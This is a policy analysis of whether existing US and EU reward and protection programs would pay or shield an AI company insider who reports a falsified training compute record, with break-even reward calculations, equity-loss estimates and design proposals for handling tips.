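Existing reward programs probably wouldn't pay for a tip about false AI records. No American program pays someone simply for showing that an AI developer gave a regulator a false training compute figure. An engineer who reported one could earn an award under the False Claims Act if the falsehood had brought in federal money, or from the SEC if it had misled investors. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which the Senate passed on May 20, 2026, would reward tips about export violations but would not cover most training and safety records. California and the European Union protect AI whistleblowers from retaliation but don't pay them.

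A useful test case is the developer that trained a model for 65 days and recorded a quarter of the true compute. Suppose it is an American company that gave the false figure to the European Commission, and an engineer who ran the chips can prove how long the training took.

### Federal money

The False Claims Act covers false statements that cost the American government money, so the engineer could use it to report a false figure in a European file only if an American government payment depended on that figure. Ranbaxy's invented Brazilian data wasn't enough on its own for the same reason.

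A federal contract could bring a tip about false AI records under the False Claims Act. In 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. If a contract like these required accurate technical documentation, including training compute, and the developer submitted a false figure, an engineer who reported it would have a case resembling Kevin Berich's against MORSECORP, because the developer would have lied directly to the agency paying it.

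She would still have to show that the figure could influence the decision to pay. An office that buys a model because it writes good code may not care whether the training took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP or four times that. It would care more if the contract allowed only models that had passed through the safety testing European law requires above 10²⁵ FLOP. The false figure would then have hidden that the developer skipped the tests, and the office would have paid for a tested model and received an untested one. A general promise to obey all applicable laws would probably not meet *Escobar*'s demanding test.

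The amount recovered also depends on the contract price. In August 2025 OpenAI agreed to sell its ChatGPT Enterprise service to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year. Triple damages on a $1 contract are $3, and penalties for one or two invoices would add little.

The Act also covers false records that reduce what a company owes the government. The engineer might argue that a developer that hid a violation cheated the Treasury out of a fine. Jeffrey Simoneaux, who worked at a DuPont chemical plant, made this argument after the company allegedly failed to report gas leaks to the Environmental Protection Agency. The Fifth Circuit rejected it in 2016, reasoning that a company doesn't owe a regulatory penalty until the government imposes one. Many suits over AI records would fail for the same reason, even if the records were filed with an American regulator, because often the developer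 has avoided only a penalty that was never imposed.

A newer Justice Department program offers up to $30,000 for tips that lead to convictions or enforcement actions, according to Superville (2026), in *Trump announces $25M federal fraud whistleblower program*. It covers certain federal health care offenses and fraud related to government programs, and it should pay part of the reward much sooner than older programs do, according to Viviani (2026), in *New $25 million whistleblower program promises big payouts sooner, DOJ says*. A false compute figure might qualify if the developer used it to defraud a government program. In that case the engineer could probably file a qui tam suit for far more money, so the new program would mainly suit someone whose evidence concerns a loss too small to interest a lawyer.

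### Investors

The SEC can pay only for tips about securities violations, so the engineer has to connect the false figure to something the developer told investors. The developer can be a private company, because the ban on securities fraud also applies to private share sales. The SEC has used that ban against people at private AI companies. In April 2025 it sued Albert Saniger, founder of a shopping app called Nate, who had allegedly raised more than $40 million by claiming that AI completed users' purchases. According to the SEC, contract workers completed them by hand.

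Three other cases about exaggerated AI claims brought in too little money for an SEC whistleblower award, which requires $1 million in sanctions. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay $225,000 and $175,000 over charges that they had overstated their use of AI. Presto Automation, a listed company, sold a voice system for taking drive-through orders. The SEC found that the vast majority of the orders had needed human help, but the company settled in January 2025 without paying a penalty.

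These companies made their AI sound more impressive than it was, whereas the engineer's employer understated its training. An understatement could still mislead investors, for example by making the developer look thrifty. But the actual training run cost only about $37.5 million more than the one in the false record, and that difference would change few investors' minds about a company that spends billions.

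The false figure might also hide a legal risk, which would probably matter more to investors. The European Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with revenue of $20 billion could be fined $600 million. If its offering documents say it complies with European AI law, the engineer's evidence shows that this is false.

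If the documents don't mention compute or compliance, the SEC would probably have a weak case. The Supreme Court held in 2024, in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners*, that pure silence does not violate the main rule against misleading statements to investors, although a statement can still be misleading because of what it leaves out. The engineer also may not know what her employer told investors, especially in a private share sale, where only the buyers see the documents.

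A public offering would make the SEC's program more useful to her. A company that sells shares to the public must describe its significant risks in a public document and then file regular reports. Anthropic was heading for a public offering in November 2026, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Staff at a listed developer can compare what they know with what the company has published, and sanctions for misleading so many investors would probably exceed $1 million.

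### Chip exports

American export rules produce many records about AI chips that a company could falsify, but no reward program clearly covers tips about them. The closest program, run by the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), covers money laundering and sanctions violations. The government used to bring some export cases under an emergency powers law that FinCEN's program covers. It can now bring them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which the program does not clearly cover, according to whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026). The law firm that published the post represents whistleblowers, so it stands to gain from a new program.

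The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (S. 1473) would amend the 2018 law to create a reward program at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. Whistleblowers whose original information leads to a fine could receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the bill in April 2025 and modeled it on the SEC's program, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Warner's office.

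Whistleblowers would not have to be American citizens. This could matter a lot, because a chip may leave the United States legally and change hands several times before it reaches a forbidden buyer. The people who see the shipping papers could be freight agents or a distributor's warehouse staff in a third country, and they could earn an award even if they had never worked for an American company.

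The awards could be large. Sen. Warner's office cites reports that at least eight Chinese smuggling networks have each carried out transactions worth more than $100 million. The 2018 law allows a civil fine of up to twice the value of the illegal transaction. If Commerce imposed the maximum on a $100 million sale and collected all of it, the award would be between

10% × $200 million = $20 million and 30% × $200 million = $60 million.

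A whistleblower may struggle to collect an award. An established chip distributor can pay a fine, but a front company in another country may have no money left by the time Commerce finds it, and the whistleblower would then get nothing. Commerce could seize the chips instead. The bill lists forfeiture of property among the outcomes that the program should reward, but it calculates awards only as a percentage of fines, so a tip that led to a seizure but no fine would apparently earn no award.

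Payment would also be less certain than at the SEC, which must pay whistleblowers who qualify. Under the Senate's text, Commerce "may pay" an award, so it could refuse a whistleblower who met every condition. Any award it did make would have to be at least 10%.

Thomas Kean, a New Jersey Republican, set out the House version in a proposed amendment to the annual defense bill. Under Kean (2026), *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, Commerce "shall pay" whistleblowers who qualify, but only for fines above $1 million. That guarantee helps someone who reports a large smuggling network, but someone who reports a small one would be better off under the Senate's text. A $400,000 fine could bring an award of up to $120,000 under the Senate's text, but no guaranteed award under Kean's.

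Kean's text would also protect an employee who had told only her boss, and it would bar employers from trying to stop anyone from contacting Commerce. The Senate's text bans retaliation for reports to an employer too, but it has the same gap as the SEC's statute, so an employee fired before she contacts officials may have no claim.

### Which false records the chip bill would reach

S. 1473 covers violations of the export control law and of any regulation, order or license issued under it. That includes false statements to the Commerce Department about exports, but not false statements to other regulators about how a developer trained or tested a model.

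| False record | Would S. 1473 reach it? |
|---|---|
| A license application that hides the real buyer of AI chips | Yes |
| A certificate that names a false final user | Yes |
| A data center's license application that conceals a Chinese customer | Yes, if the export rules require a license |
| A training compute figure sent to the European Commission | No |
| A report to California about a safety test that nobody ran | No |
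| A false safety framework published under New York law | No |

The data center entry comes closest to a training compute record. A data center that understated the computing power it supplied to a Chinese developer, to avoid needing a license under the November 2026 rules, would be hiding an export violation. Its engineers could prove the violation with the same chip counts and dates that would expose a false training record.

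The bill could also cover training compute itself if export rules depended on it, as a rule Commerce issued in January 2025 did. That rule would have required licenses to export the weights (learned parameters) of certain closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer could have avoided that requirement by understating its compute. Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

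S. 1473 would pay rewards only for fines under the export control law, so it might not cover a reporting rule even if Commerce ran it. In September 2024 the department proposed requiring quarterly reports from developers of the largest models, but it relied on the Defense Production Act instead and never finished the rule. If Congress wants the program to cover reports about training compute, it will have to create the reporting duty under the export control law or widen the bill.

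### The chip bill's progress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved Kean's version, H.R. 6322, by 43 votes to 1 on April 22, 2026, according to the wtfvote.us page tracking the bill, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee’s Passage of Export Control Legislation* says the committee approved it together with a bill to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment and another to punish the theft of American AI models. Four weeks later the Senate passed S. 1473 by unanimous consent. House leaders then held it "at the desk," according to wtfvote.us, meaning they neither sent it to a committee nor scheduled a vote.

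The bill has had almost no recorded opposition, but it has not passed the House. Kean proposed his amendment to the defense bill in June, presumably because Congress passes a defense bill every year. The amendment probably never reached a vote. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, a list of the floor amendments, includes one from Kean, but that one funds research on countering drones.

The Senate's defense bill doesn't look like a better vehicle. American Compass, a conservative policy group, names three chip measures that have reportedly found a place in a package of amendments to it, and the whistleblower program isn't one of them:

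- The AI OVERWATCH Act would write existing limits on sales of the most advanced chips into law.
- The Chip Security Act would require technology that verifies where advanced AI chips are.
- The MATCH Act would press allied countries to align their controls on chipmaking equipment with America's.

The tech industry has lobbied against all three, according to an account Sen. Banks's office (2026) published in July. If both became law, the Chip Security Act would make a reward program more useful, because a company that moved chips illegally might have to falsify their location, and its technicians would know about it.

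In early December, Congress was still considering chip controls for the final defense bill, and negotiators can add measures that neither chamber's version contains. If S. 1473 does not become law before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Protection without payment

Several laws and bills deal specifically with AI whistleblowers, but they offer protection from retaliation rather than money.

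California's SB 53 bars developers of the largest models from punishing certain employees who report a violation of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the state's Attorney General, to federal authorities or to someone in the company with the power to investigate. The largest of these developers must also provide a channel for anonymous internal reports and give the whistleblower monthly updates. An employee who wins a retaliation suit can recover legal fees.

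The protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety tester who discovers that her team's results are made up would normally qualify. The engineer who runs the chips might not, because her job is to keep a cluster working and her evidence concerns a European filing rather than a violation of California's Act. California's general whistleblower law covers ordinary employees, but it protects reports about violations of federal, state and local law, so it may not cover her report either.

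The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, would protect whistleblowers from retaliation but would not pay them for information. It would cover employees and contractors who report security vulnerabilities in AI systems, violations of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond to substantial and specific dangers to the public. Someone who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and later go to court, where they could win reinstatement and double back pay. Employers could not require workers to waive these rights. The bill would help most where federal law already requires accurate records, but no federal law currently requires developers to report their training compute.

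The European Union accepts tips like the engineer's. In November 2025 the Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, opened an encrypted channel where people who work with a developer can report breaches of the AI Act. They can stay anonymous and still answer follow-up questions. The EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered reports about the AI Act since August 2026. It bans retaliation against workers, contractors and job applicants, among others. It also lets member countries offer whistleblowers financial help during legal proceedings, but it doesn't give them a share of any fine. The directive is applied through those countries' national laws, so an engineer in San Francisco may struggle to use it against an American employer that fires her.

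The AI Office is the agency best placed to correct the false figure, because it can demand the developer's documentation and compare it with the whistleblower's account, but it would pay her nothing. The agencies that can pay her have no direct interest in whether a European compute record is accurate.

Congress may eventually create a program better suited to false AI records. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three federal proposals from late 2026, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, that would each set up an AI regulator in the Commerce Department. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, which would give developers a strong reason to make their applications look good. None of the three is law, so none could pay the engineer today, whatever its terms.

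| Program, law or bill | What it covers | Would it pay the engineer? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False Claims Act | False records that affect federal payments | Only if federal money depended on the compute figure | In force |
| Justice Department's $25 million program | Certain health care offenses and fraud related to government programs | Unlikely, and up to $30,000 | Announced in October 2026 |
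| SEC program | Securities violations, including false statements to investors | Only if the falsehood misled investors and sanctions exceeded $1 million | In force |
| FinCEN program | Money laundering and sanctions violations | No | In force |
| Stop Stealing our Chips Act | Export violations, including false license applications | No, because the figure was not part of an export filing | Passed by the Senate, pending in the House |
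| California's SB 53 | Violations of the Act and catastrophic dangers | No, protection only | In force |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | AI security flaws, dangers and violations of federal law | No, protection only | Introduced in May 2025 |
| EU Whistleblower Directive and AI Office channel | Breaches of the AI Act | No, protection and a secure channel only | In force |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts | Advanced AI models | Not now | Proposals |

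## How large must a reward be to make an AI company insider report?

Suppose reporting a false record would cost an insider at an AI company $5 million, and she has a one-in-ten chance of an award. The award would have to be at least $50 million for her to break even on average. If she would receive 30% of the sanction, the sanction would have to be about $167 million. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is far too small. European fines could be large enough, but European law doesn't offer whistleblowers a share of them. Many whistleblowers act partly out of conscience, so smaller rewards could still bring some reports. But leading AI developers pay their staff so much in shares that speaking up can be unusually expensive.

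### The break-even sanction

Money alone favors reporting when

*p* × *r* × *F* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that her tip leads to a sanction that the government collects, *r* is her share, *F* is the sanction and *c* is her personal cost. This is close to Leder-Luis's condition for filing a qui tam suit, but here the cost includes the whistleblower's career.

Take the engineer who can prove that her employer trained a model for 65 days and recorded a quarter of the true compute. With a cost of $5 million, a 10% chance and a 30% share, the sanction must exceed

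$5 million ÷ (0.1 × 0.3) = $167 million.

The 10% is a guess. Very few SEC tips earn an award, but most of them are presumably much weaker than hers. Qui tam suits usually pay if the government joins and usually fail if it doesn't, and she can't know in advance whether officials will take up her case. Her cost is also uncertain, so it helps to see how far the answer moves when one assumption changes:

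| Change to the assumptions | Sanction needed |
|---|---|
| None | $167 million |
| Her chance is 30% | $56 million |
| Her chance is 2% | $833 million |
| The award is 10% of the sanction | $500 million |
| Reporting costs her $1 million | $33 million |
| Reporting costs her $20 million | $667 million |
| A lawyer takes a third of the award | $250 million |
| The award arrives after five years, and she discounts it by 8% a year | $245 million |
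| Both the lawyer's fee and the five-year delay | $367 million |
| She would give up $2 million to see the record corrected | $100 million |

The last row assigns a dollar value to the insider's conscience. If correcting the record is worth more than $5 million to her, she will report without any reward, as Thakur did at Ranbaxy. If it is worth nothing to her, she needs the full $167 million sanction. A reward changes the decision only for people in between, who value correcting the record at less than $5 million.

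The formula also counts a 10% chance of $50 million as worth $5 million, but few people would give up $5 million of their own savings for that chance. Economists often assume that doubling a person's wealth matters equally to her however much she starts with. Suppose the engineer owns $10 million and would lose half of it by reporting. Under this assumption, losing half is as bad for her as doubling would be good, so an award she has a 10% chance of receiving would have to double her remaining wealth ten times for her to break even. That would turn her remaining $5 million into $5.12 billion, which would require a sanction of about $17 billion if she received 30% of it. If her chance were 50%, two doublings would be enough, which would take an award of $15 million.

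A colleague who owned $50 million and stood to lose the same $5 million would need an award of only about $84 million if the chance of receiving it were 10%. So people whom reporting would ruin should care much more about whether officials will act than about the percentage offered.

### What reporting has cost other whistleblowers

*Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (Kesselheim et al.) draws on interviews with 26 of the 42 relators identified in federal drug cases settled between 2001 and 2009. All 26 received money, and their awards after taxes and lawyers' fees ranged from $100,000 to $42 million. The median was $3 million in 2009 dollars, or very roughly $4.5 million today. The cases took 4.9 years on average.

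Twenty-two of the 26 had worked for the companies they accused. Eighteen said the company had pressured them, for example by threatening them or giving them worse sales territories. A few said the company had offered them money or promotions to keep quiet. At least eight described devastating financial consequences, and one lost two houses, his cars and his retirement savings. By the end, only two of the 22 still worked in the drug industry, while none of the four outsiders had changed jobs.

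Most of the relators thought their awards were small compared with the time they had spent and the damage to their careers. If they were right, the cost to a typical insider was probably above $3 million, even at drug companies, where most of the relators were not executives. A $5 million reward therefore looks reasonable, and perhaps low, for a well-paid engineer at an AI developer.

All 26 relators said the prospect of an award had not motivated them to take part in the lawsuit, and 22 still felt afterwards that they had done something important. Kesselheim and colleagues acknowledge that people have an obvious reason to give that answer. They also interviewed only people who had sued and won. Some relators said most of their colleagues had been unwilling to risk their jobs, but we can't tell from the interviews how many of those colleagues would have come forward for a larger or more certain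 sum.

Whistleblowers suffered similar harms in the 30 well-known cases that Beri and Baker collected. Between 57% and 67% faced retaliation, and reporting harmed the careers of 43% to 57%. These are ranges because some cases lack information. Reporting helped the careers of 17% to 30%, probably a larger share than among less famous whistleblowers. At least 40% had to overcome doubts that anyone would act on what they said.

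Moral motives were far more common than financial ones in these cases. That is weak evidence that money doesn't matter, because only four of the 30 whistleblowers used a legal process that could have paid them. The sample also leaves out people who considered the likely consequences for themselves and said nothing, and these are the people a reward is mainly meant to persuade.

### What an AI insider could lose

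Staff at the leading developers hold much of their wealth in their employer's shares. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares on November 19, 2026, at $83 each. Cameron (2026) reports in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* that its employees held about 1.8 billion stock options, with an average purchase price of $2.91, and more than 1.1 billion other share awards. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, puts the total value of these holdings at $232 billion for about 5,300 employees, or nearly $44 million each.

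The average overstates what a typical employee holds because early employees hold so much. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026) reports that at least 400 early hires would be worth $100 million or more. Cameron cites an estimate that 600 people would have more than $100 million and up to 2,800 would have more than $10 million. If that is right, the median employee holds a little over $10 million. These figures come from models, not a list of shareholders, and former employees own some of the shares.

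OpenAI's stock pay averages about $1.5 million per employee, roughly 34 times what major technology companies typically paid before going public, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee*. Ordinary engineers may get much less. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide to drafting better protections, cites self-reported data from before Anthropic's listing that put the median engineer's pay there at about $557,000 a year, 44% to 57% of it in equity.

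A whistleblower would lose her unvested shares, which she receives only if she stays in her job for a set time, but would normally keep the shares she already owns outright. If the engineer had $3 million in unvested shares, and her next job paid $400,000 a year less for five years, reporting would cost her $5 million. An early employee with $20 million in unvested shares would need a sanction four times as large to make up for the shares alone. Foreign employees who lose their jobs can also lose the right to stay in the country, which is hard to value in dollars.

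But a reward program needs to persuade only one person with good evidence, and some have much less to lose than the average employee. A data center technician might put only $300,000 at risk, and a $10 million sanction would then fund a large enough reward. A former employee whose shares have vested may have even less at stake. However, the people who would report for the smallest rewards often have the weakest evidence. For example, a technician may not know which model the chips were training.

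Public trading should make employees somewhat less dependent on their employer. Anthropic employees other than the founders could reportedly sell a limited part of their shares from the first day of trading (IANS, *Anthropic IPO creates over 5,000 of its employees millionaires*, 2026). An employee who has sold shares has less money at risk if she reports. But selling just before she reports could be insider trading if the falsehood would matter to investors.

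### Can shares buy silence?

*Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examined whether companies with false accounts use stock options to keep ordinary employees quiet. An option lets an employee buy shares later at a fixed price, so it becomes worthless if exposure of a fraud sends the share price below that level. The sample covered 663 companies whose shareholders had sued over alleged misreporting between 1996 and 2011.

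| Companies | Options granted to ordinary staff, as a share of all the company's stock |
|---|---|
| Accused of misreporting | 2.49% |
| Comparison companies | 1.62% |
| Accused, and an employee blew the whistle | 1.37% |
| Accused, and no employee did | 2.44% |

The accused companies that avoided a whistleblower had granted 78% more options than those that didn't. Grants also fell by 32% after the misreporting ended, as Fortune (2017) reports, which is what one would expect if managers had been buying silence. (Fortune gives the accused companies' excess over others as 14%, far less than the averages in the table imply, perhaps because the researchers adjusted for other differences.)

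Sloan replied in *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* that this evidence is "largely circumstantial" and puzzling in several respects. A company that is growing fast and short of cash may grant many options and also be tempted to exaggerate its profits, without planning to silence anyone. Managers may grant fewer options after a scandal because the share price has collapsed and staff no longer want them. The study makes it plausible that options discourage reporting, but not that companies grant them for this purpose. AI developers have another reason to pay in shares, since they compete fiercely for the same people.

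The comparison with AI records is also imperfect because false accounts usually inflate the share price, so employees with options profit from the lie. An understated compute figure would do little for the price, and a fine for it might do little damage. A fine of $1.5 billion would be about 0.1% of Anthropic's market value of $1.27 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. Spread over all the shares, it would cost an employee with $10 million of them about $12,000. If investors took the falsehood as a sign of worse to come and the shares fell by 10%, she would lose $1 million. For this kind of record, the threat of losing unvested shares is probably a much stronger reason to keep quiet than the effect of the news on the share price.

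### What current fines would pay

If the AI laws that require safety or compute records paid whistleblowers, the size of the fine would decide whether the award was worth having:

| Fine | Amount | Award at 10–30% | Average value of a 30% award at a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $100,000–300,000 | $30,000 |
| EU maximum, revenue of $4.6 billion | $138 million | $14–41 million | $4.1 million |
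| EU maximum, revenue of $50 billion | $1.5 billion | $150–450 million | $45 million |

California's SB 53 allows a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Even if the state gave the engineer the whole fine, a 10% chance of it would be worth $100,000 to her. Under a rule like the SEC's, which requires sanctions above $1 million, she would get nothing for a single violation. Violations could be added together, but reaching the break-even sanction would take 167 of them at the maximum fine. Small penalties added up to a huge sum in the Janssen case, but an AI developer sends the state only a handful of reports a year.

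The European fine of up to 3% of worldwide revenue can be much larger, but only for the largest developers. At a 10% chance and a 30% share, the break-even sanction is $167 million, and a 3% fine reaches that only if the company's revenue is at least $5.6 billion. The ceiling is based on revenue in the previous financial year, so it lags behind the current revenue of a fast-growing company. Anthropic's revenue was $4.585 billion in 2025 and $33.242 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to the investment research firm Sacra. A fine imposed in 2026 could therefore not have exceeded about $138 million, which is below the break-even sanction. If fourth-quarter revenue only matches the third quarter's $17 billion, the ceiling for 2027 will be about $1.5 billion.

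With a maximum fine of $1.5 billion, a much smaller share would be enough. A 10% chance of receiving 3.3% of that fine is worth about $5 million. But regulators rarely impose the maximum for a first violation. If the Commission imposed a tenth of it, $150 million, the engineer would need slightly more than a 30% share. The award also depends on what the company actually pays. As Kim Gwang-ho found at NHTSA, suspended penalties and money that a company agrees to spend on safety may not count.

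### How much should a government offer?

A whistleblower program exists to make companies obey the law, so the right reward may differ from the smallest one that makes up for what an insider loses by reporting. In *Of Snitches and Riches*, Givati (2017) uses an economic model to find the lowest reward that still deters violations. In this model, the reward should be higher when the violator gains more relative to the sanction, when reporting harms the whistleblower more, and when a true report is more likely to fail.

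The reward needed to deter a violation depends on how the violator's gain compares with the sanction. If a developer gains $10 million by breaking a rule and the sanction is $100 million, a 10% chance of punishment cancels the gain on average. If the sanction is $20 million, the chance has to be 50%, so the reward must be large enough to persuade more reluctant people to report. This leads Givati to the odd conclusion that minor violations may call for higher rewards than serious ones, since the law often punishes them lightly. But if the sanction is only $1 million, even certain punishment leaves the developer with a profit of $9 million, so no reward can make the fine a deterrent. A reward might still expose the false record, and the publicity might hurt the company.

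In Givati's example, young employees at a start-up may need a larger reward than older employees about to retire from a car manufacturer, because they put more future earnings at risk. Staff at AI developers also have a lot of future earnings to lose, but some are rich enough to live comfortably without working again, which makes the loss easier to bear.

Givati points out that none of the three factors appears in the tax authority's or the SEC's rules for choosing an award percentage. The SEC looks at how useful the information was, so an engineer who gave up $5 million would get no more than a retiree who brought the same evidence and gave up nothing. Basing awards on whistleblowers' losses would be hard to administer, since every whistleblower would have a reason to exaggerate them. Lost unvested shares are an exception, because the company's grant documents show how many she had.

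Givati also finds that rewards should rise when false reports are more likely to succeed. If honest companies are sometimes fined too, honesty protects them less, so the government has to make punishment of dishonest companies more likely to keep honesty worthwhile. A larger reward does this in the model because it increases true reports by more than false ones. Beri and Baker conclude from this that an AI whistleblower office should keep wrongful penalties to a minimum. They also suggest paying AI whistleblowers more than the SEC's 10% to 30%, unless the sanctions are already large enough, because AI insiders may be giving up lucrative careers in a close-knit industry.

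Very large rewards could discourage employees from reporting problems internally. In a model by Iwasaki (2025), increasing the reward for going to the authorities at first makes internal reporting more likely, but beyond some point makes it less likely, until it stops altogether. The initial rise makes sense if managers listen more carefully to employees who could profit by going to the authorities. Dey and colleagues found no significant fall in internal reports when qui tam rewards rose, so those rewards may still have been below the point where internal reporting starts to fall, but an award of $450 million could easily be above it.

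### Larger fines, minimum awards or compensation for lost shares

To get more insiders to report, a legislature could raise the fines, guarantee a minimum award, or make the company compensate whistleblowers for shares they lose.

Raising fines is the only one of these options that also punishes the developer more. Linking fines to revenue keeps them from becoming trivial as developers grow, but it does little for rewards at smaller developers. A company with $500 million in revenue, the threshold for SB 53's heaviest duties, could be fined at most $15 million under a 3% rule. An insider with a 10% chance of receiving 30% of that fine would have an expected reward of $450,000, which is enough for the data center technician but not for the engineer. Larger fines would also give companies more reason to fight each case, which could lower the chance of an award and lengthen the wait for it.

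A minimum award would pay a fixed sum once officials confirmed that a record was false, even if they collected nothing. Confirmation should be more likely than a collected sanction, because a regulator can establish that a run lasted 65 days rather than 16 without winning years of appeals. If the engineer's chance of being paid rose to 50%, a minimum of $10 million would cover her cost on average, and $15 million would be enough even if she stood to lose half her wealth. At the original 10% chance, covering her average cost would take a minimum of $50 million, so a minimum award works only if the regulator investigates and decides reliably.

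The money could come from a fund, as the SEC's awards do, but a minimum award can't safely exceed the fine. If the award were $10 million and the fine $1 million, an employee and her employer could arrange a violation, report it, pay the fine and share the remaining $9 million. Beri and Baker therefore say that a reward should always be smaller than the sanction. A program could refuse to pay anyone who helped to create the false record, but a secret agreement to split the money would be hard to detect. California would have to raise its fines before it could offer this engineer a useful minimum. A fine of $20 million would be large enough, which is far less than the $167 million that a percentage award requires.

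Compensation for lost shares reduces the cost of reporting. Ganz and Koch note that existing whistleblower laws don't explicitly cover equity, though courts would probably let an employee recover it, and they want the law to cover it explicitly. Suppose $3 million of the engineer's $5 million cost is unvested shares, and she has a 50% chance of proving that the company fired her for reporting. Full compensation for the shares would cut her expected cost to $3.5 million and the break-even sanction to $117 million. If the law doubled that compensation, as some laws already double back pay, her expected cost would fall to $2 million and the break-even sanction to $67 million.

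The advantage of this remedy is that the company pays, and the employee can recover something even if the regulator never imposes a fine. It also gives her little reason to invent an accusation, since on average she only gets back what she lost. But it does nothing to stop other companies from refusing to hire her. Five of the drug company insiders said that their former employers had kept them from getting work elsewhere, and an engineer can't easily prove why a competitor didn't hire her. Ganz and Koch also propose fining companies a share of revenue for retaliation and ideally giving the money to the employee, which could cover some of these losses. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, a fine of 0.01% would bring her $5 million.

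The law would have to state when to value the lost shares. Anthropic's employees held options with an average purchase price of $2.91 when the shares went on sale at $83. If an employee lost her job shortly before such a listing, the valuation date could affect the amount she receives more than whether the law doubles the compensation.

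## How should a reward program for AI records handle tips, secrets and false accusations?

A government agency should run the program, with engineers who can check a tip against a developer's own logs. It should ask whistleblowers to describe the false record and say where the proof is, rather than bring copies of models or code. It should pay people who played a minor part in the falsification, but pay less to those who waited to report it. The SEC's rules and S. 1473, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, cover much of this, although some of their terms suit financial fraud or chip smuggling better than false AI records. Neither gives insiders a good remedy if the agency ignores a sound tip.

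### False and mistaken tips

Rewards give people a reason to invent accusations. Beri and Baker answer this objection with a point from Givati's *A theory of whistleblower rewards* (2016): false reports harm compliance only if they succeed. In money terms, a developer does better by obeying a rule when

(*g* − *h*) × *F* > *B*,

where *g* is its chance of a fine if it breaks the rule, *h* is its chance of a fine if it obeys, *F* is the fine and *B* is what it gains by breaking the rule. Suppose the gain is $10 million, the fine is $100 million and a guilty developer has a 15% chance of paying it. If an innocent developer has a 1% chance of paying, obeying the rule saves $14 million in expected fines, which is more than the gain. If false accusations raise that chance to 8%, obeying saves only $7 million, and the developer may as well cheat.

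Even a developer that officials clear has to pay lawyers, hand over records and take engineers off other work during an investigation. The formula leaves out these burdens and the number of false tips, so it implies that thousands of false tips would do little harm if the agency rejected them all.

Invented reports have not been a major problem in several American programs, according to *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*. The National Whistleblower Center's *The Importance of Rewards* explains that the government pays only after it has vetted the information and won a case, so lying probably rarely pays. But people still send useless tips, and two people sent the SEC about 12,000 of them in one year.

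The SEC's main defense against false tips is to make whistleblowers who want an award declare, under penalty of perjury, that their information is true to the best of their knowledge (Code of Federal Regulations, *§ 240.21F-9 Procedures for submitting original information*, 2024). When the SEC (2010) proposed its rules, it said that this requirement was meant to deter false submissions. If a whistleblower is anonymous, her lawyer must verify her identity and keep her signed form. If the SEC suspects that she lied and asks for the form, the lawyer must hand it over within seven days.

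S. 1473 also requires a declaration under penalty of perjury for any award, and it denies protection from retaliation to anyone who knowingly reports a falsehood. But it lets people report anonymously without a lawyer, so the Commerce Department might never identify a liar who didn't claim an award.

Perjury law doesn't punish honest mistakes, which may be more common than lies in tips about compute. An engineer who includes calculations that the chips repeat, which the European Commission leaves out of its count, could overstate a training run's compute by a third while believing her report is correct. Harsher penalties might deter her from reporting without making her more accurate.

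Under eCFR's *§ 240.21F-8 Eligibility and forms*, the SEC can permanently bar someone who makes three or more frivolous award claims. That does little to stop a person who sends thousands of tips but never claims an award. S. 1473 would let Commerce bar people from reporting once it had found several of their reports not credible. This would control the volume better, but an engineer whose first two tips were true but too vague could lose the chance to send a third with proof. Commerce would have discretion, so it could reserve the bar for obvious abuse.

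S. 1473 would also give Commerce 60 days to decide whether a tip is credible and, if it is, to open a formal investigation. Commerce would have to update the whistleblower at least every 90 days, although it could omit anything that might compromise the investigation. Dinesh Thakur, whose first messages about Ranbaxy went unanswered, would have benefited from such a deadline. But an overloaded office can meet a deadline by rejecting tips it has no time to check. Beri and Baker cite criticism that the SEC has only 30 to 50 people to sift tens of thousands of tips a year. With 40 people and 25,000 tips, each person would have to handle two or three every working day.

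### How to check a compute tip

Sixty days is long enough to judge whether a compute tip is specific and whether its arithmetic works. To confirm the tip, reviewers need records that the developer or its suppliers made for some other purpose:

| Evidence | What it can confirm | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Job logs, which cluster software writes automatically | How many chips worked on a job, and when | Crashes and restarts, or several experiments under one project name |
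| Dated copies of the half-trained model | That training was still going on in, say, the second month | Later experiments on a finished model |
| Configuration files | Parameters and training tokens | Settings that the developer planned but never used |
| Cloud invoices | Chip-hours that the developer paid for | Other projects on the same chips |
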